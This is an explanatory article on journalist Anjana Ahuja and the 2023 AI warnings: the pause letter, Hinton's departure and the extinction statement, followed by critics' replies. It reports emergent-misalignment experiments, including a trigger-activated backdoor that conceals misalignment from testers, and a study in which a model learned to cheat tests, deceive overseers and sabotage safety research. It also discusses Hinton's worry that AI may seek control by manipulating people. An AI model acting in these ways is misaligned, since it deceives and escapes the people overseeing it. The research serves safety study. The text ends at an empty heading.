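# Anjana Ahuja and the AI warnings of 2023: Hinton's departure, the pause letter and the extinction statement

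## What were the three warnings of spring 2023?

Anjana Ahuja is a science journalist in London who writes a weekly column for the Financial Times. She has a PhD in space physics from Imperial College London and was a feature writer and columnist at The Times before she became science commentator at the Financial Times. With Jeremy Farrar, then director of the Wellcome Trust, she wrote *Spike* (2021), an inside account of the Covid-19 pandemic. Ahuja is not an AI researcher, so her view of AI risk carries no special technical authority. Her view is of interest because her job is to judge scientists' warnings for lay readers, and because she has seen one such warning come true. According to ESWI, a European group of influenza scientists, she was among the first journalists to cover a strange new pneumonia in Wuhan, in early January 2020. She told The Oxford Blue, a student newspaper, that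 an opinion writer should always imagine "your worst critic" and work out a reply, and she described changing her mind about the sugar tax. She writes about AI often enough that she tries not to do so three weeks in a row.

The warnings of 2023 followed a run of new products. OpenAI, backed by Microsoft, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Google released a rival chatbot, Bard, the same month. All three are large language models, which are neural networks (mathematical systems that learn from data) trained on enormous quantities of text. Between late March and the end of May, AI researchers and their allies issued three public warnings. Existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, had been a specialist concern, but by June it was front-page news.

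### The pause letter

The earliest of the three was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The institute is a non-profit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Fortune (2023) described it as one of the most vocal advocates of AI regulation. Its staff wrote the letter after consulting outside experts, and news outlets reported on it a week later.

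The letter's central request was that all AI labs "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4. The pause had to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the labs could not arrange that quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, explained that this would affect only a handful of companies. Ordinary AI research could continue, and existing products could stay on the market. To define "more powerful than GPT-4", the FAQ suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a fair proxy for a model's power. A pause could then apply to all runs above some threshold.

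During the six months, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and outsiders would audit the protocols. The letter also called on governments to introduce new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic material, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. The institute admitted that all this would take more than six months.

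The letter gave two kinds of reason for a pause. The first was that labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". The second was a set of questions about where the race might lead, ranging from propaganda and the automation of jobs to nonhuman minds that might "replace us" and the loss of control of civilisation. The footnotes were just as broad, citing both "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others on the harms of language models, and *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on machines that outthink humanity. A reader who cared only about present harms, such as bias and disinformation, could find a reason to sign, and so could a reader who feared extinction. This breadth helped the letter attract many signatures but made it harder to tell why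 any one person had signed.

The best-known signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The Future of Life Institute had consulted both on the text. Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak of Apple, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and a few researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, also signed. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were not among the prominent names. More than 1,100 people had signed when the letter became news, and a copy the institute made on 5 May shows 27,565 signatures. The total later reached 31,810. Some early entries were false because the text leaked before publication and pranksters added names.

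No lab paused. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, conceded a year later in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the AI companies "have not paused" and "if anything they have sped up". Six months after the letter, when the pause had plainly failed, Tegmark told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. That fits poorly with the FAQs of 31 March, in which the institute's "central hope" was that the racing companies would stop and coordinate.

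The discussion did happen. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited the letter with helping to make deep fears about AI respectable, and pointed to worried voters, voluntary safety commitments at the White House and a British summit on AI safety that November. It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused. Aguirre's list of welcome developments includes the European Union's AI Act, but the institute was already supporting that law when it published the letter.

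### Hinton's departure from Google

Geoffrey Hinton, then a vice-president at Google, did not sign the pause letter. He told Cade Metz of the New York Times that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had quit. Few people in the field had more standing. Hinton took up neural networks in 1972, when hardly anyone believed in them. In 2012 he and two students built a network that taught itself to recognise common objects in photographs, and Google paid $44 million for their company. In 2018 he shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun.

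Hinton gave notice in April 2023, spoke by telephone with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, on 27 April, and made his departure public in Metz's article on Monday 1 May. The same day, he denied that he had left in protest at Google. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quotes his message on Twitter, which said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had "acted very responsibly". His age, 75, was also a reason. In a Financial Times profile that also ran as The Irish Times' *Why ‘godfather’ of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out*, Bengio said that Hinton could have stayed and spoken out but was too loyal to do so.

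For most of his career, Hinton thought computer models were weaker than brains. By 2023 he suspected that the models had the better design, and he gave two reasons.

One concerned efficiency. In an interview summarised in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023), Hinton said the human brain has about 100 trillion connections between its neurons, while the technology under ChatGPT has between half a trillion and a trillion. Yet GPT-4 knows "hundreds of times more" than any one person. Hinton suggested that if a much smaller network can hold much more knowledge, it may have a better learning algorithm than the brain.

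The other ground was that copies of a digital model can share what they learn. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, which are just numbers. Engineers can therefore run many identical copies of a model on different machines, let each learn from different data, and send the resulting changes to all the others. Two days after the news broke, Hinton told a conference that "whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it" (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*). People cannot do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's head. A physicist has to explain quantum mechanics slowly, in words. A digital model can also outlast its hardware, since the same numbers will run on a new machine.

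The sharing argument looks much the stronger of the two. GPT-4 was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its breadth of knowledge may come from the quantity of data and not from a superior way of learning. But identical copies of a digital system can pool what they learn, whatever theory of the brain is correct. This gives a reason to expect machines to overtake people in knowledge and perhaps in intelligence, but it has no bearing on whether they would do any harm.

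People have built-in motives, such as finding food and staying alive, and AI systems do not. But to carry out a large task, a system has to set itself smaller goals, and Hinton expected capable systems to discover that "getting more control is a very good subgoal", because control helps with nearly any other aim. A system much cleverer than its users, and familiar with everything people have written about manipulation, could then get its way by persuading people to act for it. This argument has several steps, and Hinton put it forward as a worry, without proof. He also had more immediate fears: fake images and text that leave people unable to tell what is true, the loss of routine office jobs, and robot soldiers.

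Hinton was more definite about timing. He told Metz that he used to think machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", and added, "Obviously, I no longer think that." In *The godfather of AI*, a Spectator interview by Lazarus (2023), he said it was as if aliens had landed and people hadn't noticed because the aliens spoke such good English.

By Brown's account, Hinton told the conference that he had no "nice, simple solution" to propose. He thought developers should not scale the technology further until they understood whether they could control it. He also thought that a halt might be rational but was naive to expect while companies and countries compete, and he doubted that anyone could verify a global agreement, since AI work is easier to hide than nuclear weapons.

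### The extinction statement

Hinton did sign the next warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023. The full statement is 22 words long: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day of its release. This time the signatories included the heads of the leading labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio and Russell signed again. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists professors from Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. It states that the centre checked each signatory by email or personal contact,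 and that no leader of Meta had signed. The most conspicuous absentee was LeCun, who ran Meta's AI research and had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that the statement was kept to one short sentence to unite experts who agreed that powerful AI was dangerous but disagreed about how the danger would arise or what to do about it. Listing 30 possible interventions, he said, "dilutes the message". He also wanted to correct the impression, common even inside the field, that only a handful of "doomers" held such fears, when many people voiced them in private. A long list of signatories would show worried researchers how many others shared their fears.

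The one-sentence extinction statement committed its signatories to very little. It contains no mechanism, date, remedy or probability. The press release's headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", but the signatories had endorsed only the weaker claim that the risk deserves attention of the same order. Somebody who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could have signed in good conscience.

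Hendrycks defended the timing by pointing to Covid-19. He said the public had not been thinking about pandemics before 2020, and that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. Ahuja, who co-wrote the Covid-19 book *Spike*, has some expertise of her own on that comparison, unlike the one between brains and neural networks.

### Three claims that come apart

The three warnings made different claims, though it is easy to hear them as one message from one group of people. Between them, they claimed that AI could cause a catastrophe, that it could do so soon, and that a particular policy should follow. The extinction statement makes only the first claim, with a general request to treat the risk as a priority. Hinton added that the danger was close, but did not propose a policy he believed in. The pause letter makes all three claims, since a six-month halt makes sense only if the next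 few models might matter.

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 people, most of them early signatories of the pause letter, and received 37 contributions, 21 of them through conversations. Almost none of the contributors had signed with much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic scenario. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but signed because he wanted a public statement that AI was too important to leave to the free market. The sample is small and self-selected, so the proportions may not hold for the other signatories, but it is enough to show that a signature on the pause letter is poor evidence that the signer believed in the extinction scenario.

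James Koppel, another signatory, reasoned in the opposite direction. He told the students that nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. On that view, the mere possibility of catastrophe is reason enough not to build it, and the date hardly matters. Most people would want to know how likely the disaster is, how near it is, and whether a halt by some developers would prevent it or just hand the work to others before they gave up a useful technology.

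The lab chiefs who signed the May statement agreed that reducing the risk of extinction deserved a global effort, but they carried on training larger models. Altman wanted government licences for the most advanced systems and an international body like the one that monitors nuclear energy, neither of which required a pause. Hinton thought the danger was real and near, but he did not expect a pause to happen.

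## What has Ahuja written about AI risk, and how seriously does Ahuja take it?

Ahuja takes AI risk seriously, but for years she wrote about risks far more ordinary than extinction. She worried that machines would produce convincing falsehoods and that science would fail to filter them out. In September 2025 she came much closer to the warnings of 2023, with a column on language models that began producing malicious responses after extra training on a narrow task.

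Ahuja's freely available columns don't discuss the pause letter, Hinton's departure or the extinction statement, so her opinion of them is not on open record. The Financial Times had also just given the subject of AI to another journalist, Madhumita Murgia. Tobitt (2023) reported in February 2023, in *FT creates AI editor role to lead coverage on new tech*, that Murgia had become the paper's first AI editor and its lead correspondent on AI.

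AI is a small part of Ahuja's output. Between January 2025 and February 2026 she published at least 47 columns, and only three have AI in the headline: one on mathematics, one on malicious models and one on putting data centres in space. Around ten concern political attacks on science, most of them in the United States. Counting headlines may miss columns that mention AI while discussing something else, but the count suggests that threats to American research have worried her more often than the risks AI poses to humanity.

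### Accountability, fake science and machine feelings

Ahuja's earliest known column on the subject is *Moral machine vs flawed human being*, which the Dubai newspaper Gulf News republished. Gulf News lists it beside her pieces on the end of the Ebola epidemic and a solar eclipse over Europe, which suggests it dates from the mid-2010s. Only the headline and the standfirst (the short summary under the headline, often written by an editor) are openly available. The standfirst calls for a way to hold AI researchers to account and says that many of them work in "rich, private corporations". The pause letter made a similar complaint years later.

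The next piece, the Financial Times' *Generative AI is sowing the seeds of doubt in serious science*, dates from the end of February 2023, about three weeks before the pause letter. It has no byline on the newspaper's Chinese site, but it is very probably Ahuja's, because its tagline, "The writer is a science commentator", also appears on her later work.

Ahuja called chatbots "purveyors of plausibility". In her account, they assemble fluent answers from material on the internet, and some answers are false because some of that material is false. Her own best example shows that this explanation is incomplete. Meta withdrew Galactica, a text generator for science, three days after releasing it. Michael Black of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems found that it credited real researchers with papers that did not exist. Galactica need not have copied those references from anywhere,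 because a language model produces likely-sounding text, and a made-up reference can sound as likely as a real one.

Ahuja feared that fake citations could slip into scientific papers and permanently distort the literature. Ahuja also worried that anyone who wanted to cast doubt on vaccines or global warming could now use a chatbot to generate pseudoscience with footnotes, then post it online, where the next generation of chatbots could learn from it.

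She also looked at a possible defence, DetectGPT, which Eric Mitchell, a graduate student at Stanford, and his colleagues had built to recognise machine-written text. It uses a language model to measure how probable a passage is, then makes small changes to the wording and measures again. Models tend to produce the most probable wording, so changes to machine text usually lower the score, while changes to human text may raise or lower it. In early tests, DetectGPT was right 95% of the time. Ahuja warned that it worked less well on some models and that a person could defeat it by editing the text.

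In May 2024, Ahuja wrote in *The Epidemic of Bogus Science* that the publisher Wiley was closing 19 journals, some linked to large-scale fraud, and had reportedly retracted more than 11,000 papers in two years. AI was only partly to blame, and she traced the fraud to academic incentives. Universities reward researchers for publishing often, so brokers sell authorship and "paper mills" supply the papers, frequently with the help of AI. Some of the fakes were easy to spot because software that disguises plagiarism had turned "breast cancer" into "bosom peril". But Ahuja thought AI was getting better at this, and Nick Wise, a Cambridge engineer who tracks the trade, told her that most fraud probably goes undetected.

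The word "existential" appears in that column, but it refers to the integrity of science. Ahuja was agreeing with Alan Sokal, who once tricked a cultural-studies journal into printing a parody and later wrote that human survival depends on clear thinking and respect for evidence. She also listed AI with climate change, energy security and pandemics as coming challenges on which the public will need to trust scientists. The list slightly resembles the extinction statement but shouldn't be counted as an endorsement of it.

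In November 2024 Ahuja wrote a Financial Times article, *Should we be fretting over AI's feelings?*, about the possibility that AI systems might have feelings. Only the headline, standfirst and one sentence are openly available. That sentence describes the paradox that companies are racing to make machines more intelligent and more like people while worrying that they will become too intelligent and too like people. The description fits the lab chiefs who signed the extinction statement and went on training larger models well, though Ahuja does not name anyone in it.

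Ahuja's column *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?* followed on 11 June 2025. The medal is among the highest honours in mathematics. Again, only the headline and standfirst are openly available. The standfirst suggested that new models could "soon pose a threat" to the best mathematicians, which is a claim about how quickly AI is improving and not directly about whether it is dangerous.

### "We must scream"

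In the most relevant column, *How AI models can optimise for malice* (3 September 2025), Ahuja described the discovery of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task begins to behave harmfully in many other areas. Researchers had trained a model to write code with security holes. It then answered unrelated, innocent questions with claims that AI should enslave or exterminate humans, that an unhappy wife could hire a hitman, and that Nazis would make good dinner guests.

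Ahuja begins her argument with the researchers' surprise. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, the Berkeley non-profit behind the research, told her that he first took the result for a mistake. His team had asked AI experts beforehand what such training would do, and none of them predicted it. She then showed that the finding was not a fluke, because OpenAI and a group including Anna Soligo of Imperial College London had produced the same effect with different data. She concluded that "current AI safety protocols cannot reliably prevent digital assistants from going rogue", and that this should be troubling when people are rushing to give machines more power.

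Ahuja conceded that the bad behaviour was "almost cartoonish". When asked for an inspiring AI character from fiction, one model picked AM, the torturer in the short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream". But she argued that companies are putting systems with unpredictable failures into high-stakes settings, and ended by adapting the story's title: "We have mouths and we must scream."

Ahuja did not address a more awkward objection, which is that the researchers deliberately trained their models on bad data, unlike an ordinary user's assistant. She did report OpenAI's finding that retraining can bring a model back into line, but she did not consider how far this weakens her conclusion. She also named no sceptic about AI danger, in this column or in the two on fake science. That is a noticeable gap, because she advises opinion writers to picture their worst critic. How much this gap matters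 depends on the experiments.

### What the researchers did

After a language model has learned from a large amount of text, developers train it further to be helpful and to decline dangerous requests. Anyone with access can then "fine-tune" it, which means briefly training it again on examples of a particular task.

Jan Betley, Evans and six colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, on 6,000 such examples. In each, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. The researchers removed comments and variable names that revealed the flaws. None of the examples were about Nazis, hitmen or the future of humanity.

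They then asked the model open-ended questions many times and used another language model to grade the answers. On eight questions chosen for the main test, about 20% of the answers were misaligned, which is Ahuja's "one in five", compared with none from the original GPT-4o. On a wider set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. That is probably the fairer measure of the model's general behaviour, though even that rate would be disastrous in a commercial product.

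The comparison models are the most informative part of the study. One was fine-tuned on the same number of coding examples, but with secure code, and it gave no misaligned answers on the main questions, so fine-tuning on code was not the cause. Another was trained on the insecure code, but in its examples the user had asked for it for a good reason, such as a class on computer security. That model also behaved almost normally. Its training code was just as bad as the misaligned model's, so the context must have made the difference. An assistant that quietly gives flawed code to an unsuspecting user is behaving maliciously, which isn't true of one that supplies a requested teaching example.

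The team also compared its model with a "jailbroken" one, trained on examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The jailbroken model would help with such requests but seldom volunteered anything sinister. The insecure-code model did roughly the opposite. In Ahuja's example, it refused to give a recipe for napalm, then suggested robbery to somebody who wanted quick money. So the fine-tuning had not simply switched off the model's safety training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on the research, Evans also stressed that the model expressed harmful views while continuing to refuse requests.

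A further experiment strengthens Ahuja's case, though her column leaves it out. The researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. The model again gave misaligned answers to the unrelated questions when the trigger was present, but seemed normal without it. A tester who did not know the trigger could have examined the model at length and passed it as safe.

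According to the abstract, which Willison (2025) posted on his blog, the effect occurred in a range of models but was strongest in GPT-4o and one open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Putting examples of insecure code in a prompt, without fine-tuning the model, did not reproduce it. Ahuja also described a dataset of "evil" numbers such as 666 and 1488, which "tipped models into wickedness". In that experiment, the bad answers appeared mainly when the researchers phrased their questions in the same format as the training examples, so the finding is narrower than her sentence implies.

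### Why it happens, and what came next

Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, offered an explanation. Fine-tuning rewards the model for acting maliciously when it writes code, and nothing in the data rewards it for staying decent elsewhere. Two changes to the network, "be malicious in code" and "be malicious", would each fit the examples. The second may be easier for training to find, because a model trained on a great deal of human writing already contains some general representation of a malicious character. This hypothesis accounts for the security-class result, where the examples gave no reason to adopt such a character.

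Ahuja reported a similar finding from OpenAI. After its researchers fine-tuned a model on wrong information about car maintenance, the model proposed bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting as ways to get rich. The researchers attributed this to a "bad boy persona" and found patterns of activity in the network that corresponded to it. They could make the model behave worse or better by strengthening or weakening these patterns. A few hundred good examples were enough to restore the model.

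Soligo's group used bad medical and financial advice to produce emergent misalignment in much smaller models. Evans found it stronger in GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, than in GPT-4o. He also found it in reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and in models that had not yet been trained on human preferences. These results make it hard to dismiss the effect as a quirk of one product or one company's safety training.

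Ahuja's conclusion depends on whether misalignment of this sort could arise in normal training and go unnoticed, a question the charity 80,000 Hours raised when introducing an interview with Evans. The original experiments cannot answer it. Researchers at Anthropic came closer in November 2025, two months after her column. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also became more willing to deceive its overseers and sabotage safety research. The researchers had biased the experiment towards cheating by supplying the documents, but they had not trained the model on malicious answers. Their result makes Ahuja's generalisation from laboratory experiments to digital assistants look less rash than it did when she made it.

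### What this adds to the warnings of 2023

The pause letter complained that developers could not understand, predict or reliably control their models. Emergent misalignment is good evidence that they could not predict them. A small change to a widely used model had a large effect that the experts polled in advance failed to foresee, almost two years after the letter called for time to work on this sort of problem. The evidence on control is mixed. The fault was easy to repair, but somebody has to notice it first, and the experiment with the trigger gives a reason to doubt that somebody always would.

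These experiments give less support to Hinton's argument that capable systems will seek control. The models were answering questions, not making plans or gathering power, and a chatbot that says humans should be enslaved is very different from one that is trying to enslave them. But the experiments are relevant to a question his argument depends on, which is how a system could come to have bad aims that nobody chose. Such aims can apparently arise as a side effect of training on something else.

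The results hardly change the likelihood of the extinction that the statement warned about, and they can even be read as mildly good news. If bad traits occur together, good ones may too, so training a model to behave well in some areas could improve its behavior in others. Ahuja did not discuss that interpretation.

### Ahuja and other Financial Times writers

The Financial Times has published much stronger claims about AI than any of these, but they come from other writers and are easily mistaken for Ahuja's views. The best known is an April 2023 essay by Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups. Longreads' *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023) quotes his warning that God-like AI could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". Hogarth wanted companies to slow down, cooperate and accept some government oversight. *We have to manage the AI revolution*,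 published in the Financial Times in June 2026 by a writer who had devoted two previous columns to AI, described some of the dangers as "even existential" and called for a global agreement.

In her columns on fake science and on malicious models, Ahuja proposes no pause, treaty or licence, and she gives no date or probability for a catastrophe. She repeatedly returns to the weakness of the checks. In 2023, a little editing could defeat the software for detecting machine-written text. In 2024, fraud investigators were struggling to keep up with the paper mills. In 2025, a leading chatbot's safety training failed after it was trained further on 6,000 examples of bad code. Each time, she took her evidence from people who had tested the systems or caught the fakes, and she stayed fairly close to their findings until the last few lines, where she wrote more forcefully.

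## What did critics reply, and how well have their replies stood up?

Some critics of the 2023 warnings said that talk of extinction distracted people from harm AI was already doing. Others said it suited the companies that sold the technology, or that the systems were too limited to threaten anyone. One person who signed the extinction statement did not believe AI would cause extinction. The worry about corporate power has held up fairly well, while the claim that the systems were too limited has held up worst.

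### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, made this complaint two days after Hinton's departure became public. She told O'Brien (2023) in the Associated Press report *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* that Hinton was skipping over discrimination, hate language and non-consensual pornography "to worry about something farther off". She was also upset that he had not spoken out from his powerful position at Google, especially after the company ousted her colleague Timnit Gebru in 2020. The editors of *Nature* made a similar criticism. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how people assess risk in public, quotes their editorial, which called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive.

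The best version of this argument is that attention is scarce. Researchers have documented the present harms, and some remedies are ready to use. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, told PopSci (*Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*) that hypothetical risks were distracting the public and regulators from exploited labour, stolen data and biased algorithms. The institute wanted rules on transparency, accountability and working conditions, which did not depend on a theory of superintelligence.

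Hendrycks, who organised the extinction statement, replied that it would be reckless to address only present harms and also reckless to ignore them. Bengio told O'Brien that the short-term and long-term dangers were both very serious, and he had been warning about job losses, automated weapons and biased data for years. Their replies show that the two concerns are compatible, but not that people will find time for both in practice.

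Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. In three experiments in 2024, they showed some participants five headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The participants then rated AI's capacity to cause different kinds of harm, and some also rated how likely each harm was and how much it would matter.

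The catastrophic headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants still considered more likely. In the second experiment, readers of the catastrophic headlines did rate the impact of immediate harms about 0.4 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10, a difference of borderline statistical significance. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

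This is good evidence about the first reactions of ordinary readers, but weak evidence about regulators, whom Baker had also mentioned, or about the effects of years of repeated coverage. Warnings of existential risk reached the White House and Downing Street, but lawmakers kept working on other things. In an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reported that American state legislators introduced 700 AI-related bills in 2024 alone and passed dozens. The European Union also finished its AI Act. There might have been more or better rules without the warnings, but there is little sign of the crowding-out that critics feared.

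The warnings may also have distracted people in a subtler way. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) counts at least one wave of safety alarm a year since the pause letter and argues that the vocabulary misdirects public concern and policy. Sinha's example is President Trump, who told the United Nations in September 2026 that AI should be called "super intelligence" and that whoever won it would win. Trump was arguing for the race that the pause letter had opposed, and he invoked the same prospect of superhuman machines.

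### Who gains from talk of extinction?

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) published *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* on the day the extinction statement appeared. They argued that a technology's greatest risks usually come from the people who control it, and that long before an AI system could go rogue, a "rogue human" could use AI to cause the same kinds of damage. In their view, the executives who had signed the statement wanted to profit from bringing people fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters". They argued that these executives were best placed to accumulate power through AI and that the regulations the executives proposed would entrench that power.

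Lazar and colleagues also argued that if the executives thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut their data centres and hand everything over to governments, and that if they thought the danger was a long way off, other problems were more urgent. Neither conclusion necessarily follows. A danger ten years away may still be urgent if preparing for it will take ten years, which is roughly what Hendrycks meant by his comparison with Covid-19. An executive may also expect that if one company stopped, its rivals would carry on.

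Baker made a cruder accusation, calling the statement "self-serving hype". On this view, a company that says its product could end the world is advertising how powerful the product is. Hendrycks compared the signatories to the atomic scientists who warned about their own invention. The hype theory does not explain Hinton's warning, which he gave after leaving his job, or the pause letter, which the heads of the leading labs did not promote. It also does not explain Jacob Coxon, a researcher who publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned, as Sinha reports, that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. And even if a company profits from a warning, the warning can still be true.

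The argument about power is harder to dismiss because it would apply even if every executive were sincere. O'Sullivan (2025) developed it further in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, arguing that technology leaders present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it.

In November 2026, OpenAI gave critics more specific proposals to judge. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki had proposed shared limits on AI development. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Each step up would require safeguards first, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin,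 2026).

This went further than anything the lab chiefs had endorsed in 2023. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman's warning that even a perfectly aligned system "may also be beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. A cap would bind the leading companies first, so publicity alone is an unlikely reason to propose one.

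But OpenAI's proposed limits would "evolve", and could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grew. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too harsh, since a threshold that companies must justify crossing is still a constraint, but the suspicion is reasonable. The limits would be only as strict as the people who judge that confidence, and OpenAI's proposal starts with agreement among the labs.

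The choice of measure matters too. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each word that could come next, and its perplexity falls as it gives higher probabilities to the words that actually follow. (Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities given to those words.) A perplexity of ten means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely words.

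A lab could probably get round a limit on perplexity. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, with rewards for success, can presumably make it much better at real tasks without making it much better at predicting text.

The proposal also illustrates what worried Lazar and colleagues, since one of the companies that need limiting is choosing the standard. It weakens the charge that OpenAI's warnings were only marketing, but leaves the companies with most of the power to decide what counts as safe.

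### Were the systems too limited to be dangerous?

In 2023 many researchers found the warnings unrealistic. Aidan Gomez had helped write the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, and ran Cohere, an AI company in which Hinton had invested. He told O'Brien that the fearmongering was "detached from the reality" of what the models could do and relied on "extraordinary leaps of imagination". He thought it harmed practical efforts at regulation.

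The most prominent sceptic was LeCun. In October 2025 The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported that LeCun had called Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning of AI's dangers while building the kind of system he warned about. LeCun considered large language models overrated and thought they were heading for a technological dead end.

This was largely right as a description of the models of 2023. GPT-4 made things up and could not have taken over anything. Hinton answered that the direction and speed of progress mattered more than the current state of the technology, so the real test of the criticism is how the technology developed afterwards.

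One measure is ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that test reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored about 5%. That December, the company's o3 model scored 75.7%.

A rise of that size within a year is hard to reconcile with the view that language models are a dead end. A defender of LeCun could reply that o3 owed a lot to reinforcement learning and was no longer the plain language model he had in mind. But OpenAI achieved this rise by building on language models, which should not have been possible if the approach led nowhere.

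An AI system can score highly on a test and still be far from able to hurt anyone. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles complex professional work. Evidence from programming partly supports both sides. In a note in autumn 2026, Narayanan accepted that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, which goes well beyond solving puzzles. But he added that these companies still need people and deliver software only moderately faster, and that the gains for users remain unclear.

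Some sceptics now make a more defensible argument. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, accepts that AI can do damage but says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or even whether one is possible. He expects that building one would take many more innovations, and that larger language models will not be enough. He may be right, since no result so far amounts to superintelligence. But research is moving so fast that readers can infer little about when it might arrive from the claim that many innovations are still needed.

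### AI as normal technology

Kapoor and Narayanan make the most careful sceptical case. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing, and Narayanan (2026) told machine-learning researchers in a lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, "We're not AI skeptics." They argue that the danger comes from power, meaning the ability to change the world, and that people can decide how much of it to give a machine. They compare AI to electricity, which transformed society over decades as factories and institutions adapted.

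In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could help to find out. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. The asteroid was either going to hit or going to miss, and better measurements would reveal which.

They also saw reason for optimism, because an AI system has to prove itself on small tasks before anyone trusts it with large ones, so a system with dangerous habits should fail early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

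To their credit, they also made a prediction that others could check, which was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Professional forecasters still beat the best bots in the tournaments that the forecasting site Metaculus ran in 2025, but the prediction is about what AI will eventually be able to do, so these early results don't settle it. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes the prediction, although its author thinks Kapoor and Narayanan are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035.

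### What the incidents of 2026 add

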